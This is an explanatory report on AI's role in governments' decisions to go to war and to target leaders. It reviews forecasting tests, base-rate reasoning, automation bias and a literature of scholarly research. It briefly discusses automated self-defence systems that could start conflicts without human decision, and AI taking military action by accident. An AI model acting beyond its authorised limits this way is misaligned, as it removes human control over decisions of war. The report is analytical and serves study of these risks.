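# AI in Decisions to Go to War and to Target National Leaders

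## What does it mean for AI to inform a decision to go to war?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that imitates aspects of intelligent human behaviour, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or summarising reports. Governments use it to sort intelligence, forecast threats and locate adversaries. Most public debate about military AI concerns weapons, especially those that could choose and kill a target without a human order. A smaller body of research, most of it written since 2018, examines AI's role earlier, when a government is still deciding whether to go to war.

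Scholars call the decision to go to war a resort-to-force decision, meaning a state's decision whether and when to begin using armed force against another state or group. The American and British governments made one when they chose to invade Iraq in 2003. Decisions about how to fight come afterwards and mostly fall to other people. For example, the Israeli military used an AI tool named Lavender to identify targets in Gaza after the war had already begun. The UN Charter governs the decision to start a war, while international humanitarian law governs how it is fought. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe the shift in focus from how wars are fought to whether to start them as a move from the battlefield to the war-room.

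Mistakes in the war room are also harder to recognise. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) compares AI advice with military codes. Users of a code know what they want from it, and they learn it has failed when the enemy acts on their messages. But a government that attacks first because software classified troop movements as preparation for an invasion will probably never learn whether the invasion was coming.

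### Where AI enters the chain

Leaders see little raw evidence. Analysts turn information from satellites, intercepts and informants into judgements about what an adversary is doing and why. Military staff and legal advisers prepare options, and a president or cabinet then chooses, in some countries with a vote of the legislature.

AI can do part of the work at every step before the decision to go to war. At the lowest level, as Müller and colleagues describe it, software spots enemy vehicles in an image, a job for junior staff. At the middle level, it finds patterns in an adversary's movements or communications, work that trained analysts would otherwise do. Near the top, it does the work of senior analysts, using a broad range of data to offer probable scenarios and perhaps recommend courses of action.

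Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, imagine a system that joins these steps. Networks of sensors watch for missile launches, weapons fire and unusual traffic on strategic routes, and one set of AI models compares the readings with those from peacetime. Another set searches intelligence reports, news and transcripts for anything out of the ordinary. Both contribute to a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to a further set of models. These models use data on geography, military resources and the adversary's movements to propose strategies for using force. The leader also has human advisers and may ignore the proposals. Assaad and Williams worry more about subtle influence during this process than about a leader declaring war simply because AI recommended it.

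AI can inform a decision to go to war by helping a leader compare options. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, suggest that a state expecting an attack might use software to estimate how much damage it would suffer by waiting if the threat is real, and how much it would cause by striking if the threat is not. An algorithm might also recommend hitting a particular command centre instead of a missile site because that would stop the attack sooner. But they warn that a small bias in one output can feed into the next calculation and skew those that follow, leaving the leader to choose freely among options partly shaped by the error. A human signature on the order is therefore little evidence of how far software shaped the decision.

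### Machine learning and language models

Nearly all of the systems in this literature rely on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People may label the examples ("tank", "lorry") and have the software adjust itself until it reproduces the labels. They may give it unlabelled data and have it find clusters and unusual cases. Or they may score its outputs and have it adjust to get better scores. In each case the software learns which things tend to occur together, and Deeks and colleagues stress that this is correlation, not causation. If missile launchers left their garages before past attacks, the next departure will raise the estimated risk, even if the crews are only going on exercise.

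A large language model is an AI system that produces answers, analyses and plans in ordinary language. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the words the model is trying to predict. Developers can then refine the model for a particular job using human feedback and much less data.

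Erskine and Miller conclude from this that such models do not seek the truth; they always make things up, and sometimes the result matches reality. This fairly describes the basic training task, but it goes too far as a judgement of the models' usefulness, because only tests, not the training method, can show how often a system's answers are right. It is easier to accept their narrower warning that a leader who mistakes fluent prose for considered judgement may check it less.

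Language models are already available to the people who write assessments. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic partnered with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. That month Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies, and its partner Scale AI promoted a version for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. In 2025 the US Department of War announced that it was putting Google's Gemini on a department platform.

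None of this shows that a government has consulted a model about starting a war. Assaad and Williams knew of no decision-support system used directly for that purpose, only of indirect use through the collection and analysis of intelligence. Erskine and Miller nevertheless call direct use "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that the claim is speculative. They cite the spread of AI into medicine, courts and aviation, states' fear of falling behind their rivals, and the commercial interest of the companies selling AI. These are good reasons, but the forecast is hard to check. Governments deliberate about war in private, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that there is none.

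### Advice and automatic response

The literature distinguishes two ways AI could influence the start of a war. The first is decision support, in which software gives people predictions, assessments or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Everything in the chain described above is of this type. The second is automated self-defence, in which a state authorises a system in advance to detect an attack and respond with force without a further human decision.

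Some automatic defences are old, such as the Phalanx gun, a fixed system for dealing with incoming threats. Deeks and colleagues consider a more ambitious system that can hit back. They think cyber operations are the most likely setting, because an attack may unfold too fast for anyone to deliberate. The software would have to determine whether an intrusion is serious enough to count as an armed attack or is a lesser wrong, then launch the corresponding kind of response and keep it within legal limits. Similar problems could arise with air defences, or between uncrewed submarines that meet at sea.

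The danger grows when both sides have a system that responds to attacks automatically. Two states could then be in an armed conflict before either government knew it. Deeks and colleagues point to the stock market crash of 2010, when automatic trading programs reacted to one another and set off a downward spiral. They propose that such a system do only what is needed to stop the attack, and that an alarm bring in a human before it does anything more. They regard the idea of giving a computer the general decision to take a country to war as science fiction.

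Officials often answer such worries by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that no action is taken until a person decides to take it. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine runs alone once someone has set it up. Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition, but automated self-defence has a human on the loop at most.

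When AI informs a decision to go to war, a person still gives the order. That person may not understand the advice or have any practical way to question it, and Erskine and Miller fear that the human role could shrink to endorsing the computer's output. The line between informing a decision and automating it is also not fixed. They note that once a state connects an advisory system to the network that carries commands, it becomes technically feasible to turn the system's recommendations into automatic action.

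### Why strikes on leaders belong here

Leadership decapitation means killing or capturing an adversary's top leaders in order to paralyse, coerce or topple the regime or group. It can be a decision about how to fight a war that has already begun. In 1943 American codebreakers read the travel plans of Admiral Yamamoto, who had commanded Japan's naval forces at Midway, and American forces shot down his aircraft. The United States and Japan had been at war for more than a year, so the decision was only about whom to target.

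An attack on an aircraft carrying a head of state can start a war if none is under way. In peacetime, the output of software that tracks a leader's movements therefore bears on whether to go to war, even though the software may look like an ordinary targeting tool. A report that a president will be in a known building tomorrow morning also gives a government a reason to attack then. The issue became a practical one in 2026, when a strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

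Decapitation is also relevant to automated self-defence. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of an attack has a motive to pre-delegate, or authorise subordinates or machines in advance to use force if the leadership is dead or cut off. Deeks and colleagues briefly mention leadership decapitation as a situation outside cyber conflict in which a state might need to let an algorithm decide.

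### The research project and its four complications

Deeks, Lubell and Murray, three scholars of international law, published their article in the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy* in 2019. When Deeks introduced it on the legal site Lawfare, she wrote that the three believed it was the first project on AI's role in the resort to force. Only a few others studied the subject in the next few years, including Wong and colleagues, who ran a wargame on deterrence in 2020, and Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in 2022.

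Much of the later work comes from a single project led by Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University. Erskine convened its workshops with Steven E. Miller of Harvard, the editor of *International Security*. Australia's Department of Defence funded the project, which ran from June 2022 to July 2025 according to the university's official record, *AI, Automated Systems, and Future Use-of-Force Decision Making*. Participants met in Canberra in June 2023 and July 2024, and they presented their draft recommendations to senior civil servants and officers at a one-day roundtable.

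Two special issues followed. The *Australian Journal of International Affairs* published *Anticipating the Future of War*, with thirteen articles, in 2024. *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* published *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, with fourteen, in January 2026. Erskine and Miller's introduction to the first issue has the same main title as the second issue. The 2024 call for papers for the second issue, also titled *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, asked for short pieces of 4,000 to 6,000 words and required them to deal with the decision to resort to war. The contributors include lawyers, philosophers, engineers, mathematicians and a serving US Army officer.

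The source of the project's funding deserves some thought. In the project's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine (2025) thanks defence officials for comments on the recommendations and says that the authors alone are responsible for the content. The recommendations do not simply promote AI, since the sociologist Jenny Davis urges a ban on automating resort-to-force decisions. Still, the project starts from the premise that AI will enter these decisions, and it spends more effort on how to manage that than on whether governments could prevent it.

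The editors organise both collections around four "complications" that they expect AI to bring.

The first concern is that AI displaces human judgement. States interpret each other's actions on the assumption that the people on the other side deliberate, feel fear and understand signals. In one of Deeks's scenarios, an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot recognise a warning shot as a warning. Such misreadings can cause escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, even though neither government wants it. They also weaken deterrence, which depends on each side being able to predict how the other will respond to a threat.

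People who use AI systems may defer to them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without adequate checking or to miss what it fails to flag. If they rely on a system for long enough, they may also lose the skill to work without it, and this deskilling may extend to moral judgement. Contributors disagree about the overall effect. Neil Renic, who writes on the ethics of war, expects these tools to weaken the wisdom that such decisions need, while the philosopher Karina Vold thinks they could support tired and overloaded commanders.

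Opaque AI systems can also undermine the legitimacy of a decision to go to war. Other states and a country's own citizens expect a government to explain why it went to war. Britain's Chilcot inquiry, for example, examined the case for invading Iraq. Deeks and colleagues observe that nobody will be satisfied with "We went to war because the computer told us to." But with some forms of machine learning, not even the developers can say how much weight the system gave to troop movements or social media chatter.

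The last complication is that AI may affect organisations as well as individuals. It may alter chains of command or change what a ministry can learn from its own mistakes, for better or worse. The American intelligence community has 18 member organisations, many of them rivals, and Erskine and Miller think they will probably build separate systems. A president could then face several AI-generated assessments that contradict one another.

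Most of the articles touch on more than one of these themes, and the editors group each under its most prominent one. Many rely on conceptual arguments, historical cases and invented scenarios, which can show how something might go wrong but not how often it would. An exception is an experiment in which Paul Lushenko, the army officer among the contributors, surveyed American officers about when they would trust AI.

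## What can AI tell a government that is deciding whether to fight?

A government considering war needs to know whether an attack is coming, what its adversary intends, and what each of its options would lead to. AI can help with all of these, but to very different degrees. It works best when there are many past cases to learn from and the right answer soon becomes known, but decisions about war rarely meet either condition.

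### Is an attack coming?

Intelligence agencies call their attempts to answer this question "warning". *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) draws on interviews with officials, academics and companies in Britain and the United States, and identifies three types of model. The first scores each country's risk of instability, sometimes two years ahead. The second estimates how an expected event, such as an election, will turn out, usually weeks or months ahead. The third predicts where something will happen, such as where troops will go next, but often only within the coming week. Longer-range forecasts tend to add less to what a government already knows. For example, a minister doesn't need a model to know that Niger is at higher risk of instability than Denmark over the next two years. A forecast of where troops will be later this week is more useful, but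 it leaves only days to act.

The best-known military example is Raven Sentry, a tool for predicting Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Erskine and Miller attribute such a tool to Silicon Valley contractors working with American special forces. According to Gradient Consulting's *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks*, the contractor was Rhombus Power, a data company and a client of the consultancy. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Raven Sentry as a sign of what AI forecasting can do, but they give no figure for its accuracy. Predicting Taliban attacks was also easier than predicting the start of a war. The Taliban attacked often, so the tool had many past cases to learn from, and its users could soon see whether a prediction had come true. Since the United States was already fighting in Afghanistan, the tool could inform decisions about how to fight but not the decision to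 go to war.

According to The Star's *US intelligence agencies’ embrace of generative AI* (2024), an Associated Press report, Rhombus also predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80% certainty four months in advance, for an American government client. Its system draws on public data, including news and satellite images, from more than 5,000 streams in 250 languages. In The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023), its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the company examines details as small as local business transactions.

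The forecast was right, but one correct forecast is not enough to establish how reliable a system is. If a company's 80% forecasts are accurate, about one in five should still turn out wrong. Checking this would require a full list of the company's past forecasts, including any invasions it predicted that never happened. Rhombus says it also alerts clients to imminent North Korean missile launches, but the Associated Press does not report the rate of false alarms.

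Much of the AI in intelligence agencies finds and summarizes information rather than forecasting. Thousands of American analysts use Osiris, a CIA tool that runs on unclassified data, writes summaries with notes on their sources and answers follow-up questions. In 2019 Rhombus searched the internet and dark web for Chinese fentanyl traffickers and found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts had. In May 2024 Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, subject to accreditation. Such tools can help warn of war without estimating its likelihood, because an analyst who finds the relevant intercept on Monday instead of Friday gives the government four more days' warning.

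### How good are the forecasts?

Public forecasting tests offer better evidence than companies' success stories because they cover many questions and count the failures. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

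The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, one of the main tests of AI forecasting. Nobody knows the answers to its questions when forecasters receive them. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates others from databases, including ACLED, which records individual incidents of political violence. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081 (lower is better). The gap then closed quickly, and in July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

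AI has also done well in open competition. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. These systems use language models to read news and data, and some combine several models that research parts of a question and then debate the answer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do a week's research in half an hour, so it can look up how often similar events have happened where a human would have to guess.

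Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity because the superforecasters' scores on ForecastBench come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) points out that forecasters are given the current market price with each market question, so a system could score well by copying the price. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on the test had clearly beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. But the superforecasters had not clearly beaten it either, and in the Metaculus Cup humans and AI systems competed at the same time. The evidence is good enough to conclude that AI now forecasts ordinary political questions about as well as the best people do. This is a change from April 2025, when Balakrishnan and colleagues found no system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints.

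The evidence on armed conflict is thinner, and some of it concerns older models. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two language models whether, over the next 30 days, deaths from fighting in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level. The test covered 22 countries and 660 cases, of which 132 were real escalations. The models received only the country's name and the dates. In the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage for their level of violence, Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases. In the four countries with the most coverage by the same measure, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

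Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting. A simple statistical formula that used recent deaths and incidents, but not the country's name, did better overall. The comparison is not quite fair, since the formula had recent data and the models had none. But when Nemkova gave the models a three-month trend in the number of incidents, their overall scores fell. The results show how a model can look sensible on average but be useless for telling a calm month from a dangerous one. They are a poor guide to how today's forecasting systems would do, since those search for news and are much stronger.

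A language model can help improve existing forecasts even when its own are less accurate. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) compared four small language models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistics on 4,974 questions, a few of them about conflict. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the two sources still improved the existing forecasts by about 3%, because the models sometimes erred in a different direction. The gains were larger where few people had taken part in the market or crowd, which is closer to the situation of an intelligence agency working on a secret question. Showing the models the existing forecast first cut the benefit by about half, so an agency that wants a second opinion from a model should probably get it before telling the model what its analysts think.

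Tests of AI on past wars can be misleading because a model's training data may include how those wars ended. Instructing the model to ignore this information does not reliably work, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026). That study therefore used a conflict that began after the models were trained. This precaution is necessary, but it leaves researchers with very few wars to test on.

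### Why most warnings would be false alarms

Suppose a government has a system that detects 95% of coming attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the weeks in which no attack is coming. Suppose too that the chance of an attack by a particular neighbour in an ordinary week is 1 in 1,000, or about one attack every 19 years. If the system gives a warning, the chance that an attack is coming is about 9%, not 95%.

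The reason is that there are so many quiet weeks. In 1,000 weeks there will be about one attack, which the system will probably detect. There will also be about ten false alarms in the other 999 weeks, so only about one warning in eleven is real. Bayes' rule gives the exact figure:

P(attack | warning) = P(warning | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(warning)

= (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

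The probability of attack before the warning is called the prior. In this example it is simply the base rate, or how often attacks happen in general. The answer changes enormously with the prior, even though the system stays the same:

| Chance of attack before the system reports | Chance after a warning | Chance if there is no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | about 1 in 20,000 |
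| 1 in 100 | 49% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | about 1 in 180 |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | about 1 in 21 |

A warning is weak evidence in quiet times but close to conclusive in a severe crisis. The lack of a warning is very reassuring in quiet times, but in a severe crisis it still leaves an uncomfortable risk.

Even if the system caught every attack, the chance of an attack after a warning in an ordinary week would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A second warning from an independent system with the same accuracy would raise it from 8.7% to 90%. But two systems that analyse the same satellite images, or use the same underlying language model, are not independent. They may both be wrong for the same reason, and the second warning could then add almost no evidence.

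Nemkova's formula shows the same effect with real data. In the four countries with the most news coverage, it caught all five escalations, but less than a quarter of its warnings were right, which implies about 17 false alarms.

Analysts reading a warning would know whether relations had recently collapsed, and would start from a higher prior if they had. The result depends heavily on that prior, which the warning system does not supply. Analysts may also count the same evidence twice. If they raise their estimate to 1 in 10 because troops are moving towards the border, and the software then gives a warning because of the same troop movements, the 91% in the table is much too high.

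### What does the adversary intend?

Satellites can show how many tanks a state has moved, but the state may be preparing to invade, bluffing or training. Deeks and colleagues cite Iraqi troop movements towards the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s as a case where a state might threaten force to provoke a reaction without planning to use it. Software trained on such cases would have to account for politics, economic interests and psychology as well as troop numbers.

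A leader may have no settled intention to discover, either because they have not decided yet or because they will decide on impulse. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that even good classified intelligence often fails to reveal what a leader will do, although the CIA has tried using AI to help its analysts anticipate leaders' decisions. They also point out that no agency would have had any reason to watch the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. They compare forecasting conflict to forecasting a forest fire, where analysts can track the dry wood and work out where a fire would spread without knowing when someone will strike a match.

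Adversaries also try to mislead. Deeks and colleagues imagine an aggressor that attacks through computer systems in a third country, hoping that the victim will retaliate against the wrong state. The aggressor supports the deception with fake communications, forged videos and automated social media accounts, which the victim's software may take in as evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) expect this difficulty to last, because if AI becomes good at predicting the answer to a problem, an intelligent enemy will try to change the problem. Weather forecasters do not face this difficulty, since cyclones do not react to forecasts. They also have far more data, and Balakrishnan and colleagues add that even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, about which much is known.

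AI might still be useful for suggesting explanations that a government has overlooked. In a brief for Erskine's policy report, the international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that it could help leaders recognise when an adversary is acting out of fear, including fear of something the leaders themselves have done. They develop the idea through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet officials. No one has yet tested whether it would work on a real leader. But it requires less of the technology than prediction does, because a suggestion can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. A leader who hears that a build-up may be defensive can look for more evidence or call the other side.

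### What would each option lead to?

A leader choosing between options needs to know how likely war would be after a strike, after sanctions or after doing nothing. Forecasters call these conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them, about a year before the article appeared, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought in late 2026 that AI was improving but still behind the best superforecasters. A war cabinet therefore can't assume that AI's success in forecasting contests carries over to the conditional questions it most needs to answer.

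Even an accurate forecast of what would follow a strike may mislead a government. Governments tend to launch strikes when relations are already very bad, so wars may often follow strikes that did not cause them. Software that has learned this pattern could correctly predict war after a strike and still be wrong about whether holding back would prevent the war.

AI models also have few past cases to learn from. Deeks and colleagues note that states have recognised relatively few incidents as armed attacks since the UN Charter came into force, and that these differ so much that comparing them may be pointless. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, most collections of conflict data hold only dozens or hundreds of cases, while tens of thousands would be desirable. Older cases become less useful as weapons, alliances and leaders change. A model trained on wars fought before cheap drones may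 wrongly predict the losses in the next one.

AI can more easily widen the range of possibilities a government considers. Balakrishnan and colleagues find it especially promising for listing what might happen after a sudden shock, particularly in regions that intelligence agencies normally neglect. Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director of analysis at the CIA, told the Associated Press that wargaming would be a "killer app" for generative AI. A list of scenarios can be valuable even without probabilities, provided that nobody mistakes a vivid scenario for a likely one.

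### Prediction and judgement

Even if AI could answer all three questions perfectly, a government would still have to decide how much each answer mattered. Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a launcher is about to fire. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, such as how many lives to risk for a piece of territory. Drawing on economics, they argue that human judgement becomes more valuable when machines make prediction easier, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

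The base-rate example shows how the two combine. Suppose a government can only strike first or wait. Let *r* be how many times worse it is to wait when the attack is real than to strike when it is not. If *p* is the probability of attack, waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *r*, and striking has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Striking is better only when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *r*).

If waiting is ten times worse, the threshold is 9.1%, and a warning that puts the chance of attack at 8.7% is not quite enough. If it is twenty times worse, the threshold is 4.8%, and the same warning is enough to favour striking. More data on troop movements couldn't settle which figure is right, because *r* reflects how much a government values its own people's lives, other people's lives and its reputation. The calculation is also much too simple to use in practice, because it ignores the law and every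 option besides striking and waiting. For example, a 9% risk of attack is a good reason to put forces on alert or telephone the other capital.

Benjamin Zala, a scholar of nuclear politics, makes a related recommendation in Erskine's report. Zala wants states to limit their uses of AI-assisted warning and prioritize tasks such as working out how to evade an attack or checking compliance with arms control agreements. A false alarm would do much less damage in these tasks than in a decision to strike.

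Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is. Where data is plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics, they expect machines to take over. Where the goal is clear but data is poor, automation is dangerous because a weapon may hit the wrong target. Tasks with plentiful data but difficult judgement, such as intelligence, suit people and machines working together. Strategy and command usually combine poor data with difficult judgement, so people keep the advantage there. A decision to go to war belongs with strategy and command, although much of the intelligence that leads up to it does not. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

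Their division is harder to maintain with language models, which became widely available only after they wrote. A government can ask such a model what to do as well as what is likely to happen. Any recommendation to strike or wait depends on how lives, territory and reputation are weighted, and perhaps nobody in the government chose the weights. Judgement can also enter through the training data. Deeks and colleagues expect that a state reluctant to use force would train its software on different historical examples than a more aggressive state would. Each would then get advice that matched its existing outlook and looked like neutral analysis. It therefore makes sense for officials to ask for the forecast separately and to write down their own values before they see any recommendation.

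Researchers also have no agreed way to score the decision itself. They can give a forecast of invasion a Brier score once the forecast date has passed. But if a government mobilises after a warning and no attack comes, the mobilisation may have deterred the enemy or been unnecessary. People still disagree about decisions to fight wars that ended long ago. Without a settled record of good and bad decisions, developers cannot train a system to make good ones the way they train it to recognise a tank.

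### Three ways for errors to build up

The answers to the questions above also affect one another, because a government's systems will feed them into other systems. Assaad and Williams use their hypothetical chain of sensors, threat analysis and strategy models to explain three kinds of complexity.

The first, interactive and nonlinear complexity, comes from the links between parts. Suppose the model that tracks an adversary's forces was trained on civilian data from peacetime. In a crisis, it may get a unit's location wrong. Other software then predicts the unit's next move from that wrong location, and the strategy model proposes a strike to stop it. The recommendation may look so unlike the original mistake that nobody can trace it back.

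Software that learns makes calculations too complicated for its users to follow. If such a system unexpectedly reports preparations for an attack, a leader's staff may be unable to tell whether it has malfunctioned or detected a rare but real event. They may then trust it too much or ignore it when it is right. Language models have improved on this somewhat, because they can write out reasons for their forecasts, and an adviser can check the facts and base rates in those reasons. But the written reasons may not be what produced the forecast.

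Dynamic complexity comes from speed and scale. A sensor may report a launcher's movement within seconds, while an informant's message takes days to arrive. If software combines the two reports, the leader may see a launcher in position alongside an order to fire that the enemy cancelled before the launcher moved.

None of this measures how often AI goes wrong, and people on intelligence staffs also pass on errors and combine old reports with new ones. The difficulty of testing is more distinctive to AI. Assaad and Williams point out that a realistic test may be impossible until leaders have made a decision and seen the consequences. Engineers can test an aircraft's software on thousands of flights, but they will have no such trial for software that advises on starting a war.

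### Is direct use "imminent and inevitable"?

Erskine and Miller forecast that AI will soon contribute directly to decisions on war. They admit that this is speculative, and they base it partly on changes in the AI industry. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on military and warfare applications but kept its ban on weapons. That December it partnered with Anduril, a defence company, to work on air defence and help military and intelligence personnel decide faster. In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Erskine and Miller argue that such companies also help create the race they say they must win, because fears about national security help the companies resist regulation.

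The evidence for their forecast depends on what counts as use. There is good evidence that governments use AI systems such as Osiris and Raven Sentry in intelligence work, but much less evidence that they use AI in the advice that reaches leaders. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, but not what the work was. Palantir promised that its partnership with Anthropic would help officials make decisions, but a sales promise is poor evidence of what officials do. There is still no public case of a government using AI in deciding whether to go to war, and reports about AI in the 2026 war on Iran mostly concern finding and striking targets.

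The word "inevitable" is also too strong, because governments have refused some uses of AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and France, Britain and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022. These commitments rule out automating these decisions but still allow AI to advise, so they do not refute Erskine and Miller. They do show that military competition does not always prevail. The forecast also has no date, so no delay could prove it wrong.

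A more sceptical view comes from Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, researchers at the think tank RAND. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they considered six ways in which AI could lead to war. As RAND summarises them, AI might:

- give a state an advantage that tempts it to attack
- lead its rivals to attack before that advantage grows
- make aggression cheaper
- cause unrest at home that leaders try to deflect abroad
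- take military action by accident
- give leaders incorrect or very hawkish advice

The researchers think none of these is likely to start a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons deter attacks, and institutions and human oversight also reduce the risk.

The RAND argument is not really a reply to Erskine and Miller, because AI could inform every decision about war without causing a major one. The two sides disagree more about human oversight, which the RAND researchers count as a safeguard and Erskine and Miller fear automation bias will weaken. The RAND argument is also about major wars. Its reasons apply less well to a limited strike on a state without nuclear weapons, where deterrence is weaker and leaders may expect to control what follows.

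Governments may already have used AI directly, in a weak sense, without anyone noticing. An adviser who asks a chatbot to list the arguments for and against a strike, then puts some of them in a memo to the president, has brought AI into the decision. The government would not need to buy a special system or announce a policy, and the memo might not mention the chatbot. Officially using a system to advise a cabinet on whether to fight is a much bigger step. Weissgold doubts that presidents would ever accept an assessment whose only explanation was that "the black box just told me so".

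## Do leaders and officers defer to machine advice?

The RAND researchers count human oversight as a safeguard against war, but it is a poor one if the people in charge approve whatever the software recommends or ignore it when it is right. Psychologists have studied both failures since at least the 1990s, often in aviation and medicine. The few experiments with military participants are recent and tested cadets and officers, not heads of government.

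### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person who acts on a wrong prompt from a machine makes an error of commission. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, partly because their automated systems failed to tell friend from enemy. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by routinely leaving the system on its automatic settings. A person who misses something because the machine did not flag it makes an error of omission. For example, an analyst whose software flags nothing unusual on a border may never open the satellite images that show tanks gathering there.

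An error of commission could lead a government to attack a neighbour that was only holding an exercise, and an error of omission could leave it unprepared for an invasion. Omissions are harder to study because nobody keeps a record of the images that analysts didn't open.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust one's own judgement over a computer's advice, even when there is good evidence that the computer does better. It can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification.

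Sensible reliance on a machine is easily mistaken for bias. Someone who follows a system that is right nine times out of ten is behaving sensibly, even the one time it is wrong. To call deference a bias, researchers need to know how often the machine is right and how well the person would do alone. They can measure both for aircraft identification but neither for decisions to go to war, so nobody can say how much a president should rely on a machine, or whether a particular president relies on it too much.

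### What pushes people each way

People rely on a machine more when its answers are hard to check. Horowitz and Kahn take it as settled by earlier research that time pressure and difficult tasks increase this reliance, because they use up the attention a person needs to check the answer. A heavy workload has the same effect. In thesis experiments with lay users, Zhang found that people were especially likely to over-rely on AI when decisions were hard and after they had used the system repeatedly. Showing users which features of a case had led to the recommendation did not solve the problem.

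People also tend to defer more to systems with a good track record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen the software get 200 reports right has little reason to check the next one. Improving a system reduces the number of mistakes, but can make those that remain more dangerous because people are less likely to catch them.

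People trust a machine less after they have seen it fail, even if it is usually reliable. This is a serious problem for systems that warn of attack, since most of their warnings in quiet times will be false. Staff who have investigated ten false alarms may ignore the next warning, even in a crisis.

People are less willing to take advice when they are confident in their own ability or when the stakes are high. The stakes of a decision to go to war should therefore make a leader wary of a machine's advice, but exhaustion, the difficulty of the decision and, in some crises, a short deadline should make that advice more attractive. Experiments have not shown which effect would be stronger. Participants in the studies below identified drawings of aeroplanes, so their mistakes had no consequences comparable to those of a decision to go to war.

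### How often people take a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was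 right. On average, one round in nine included no advice, for comparison.

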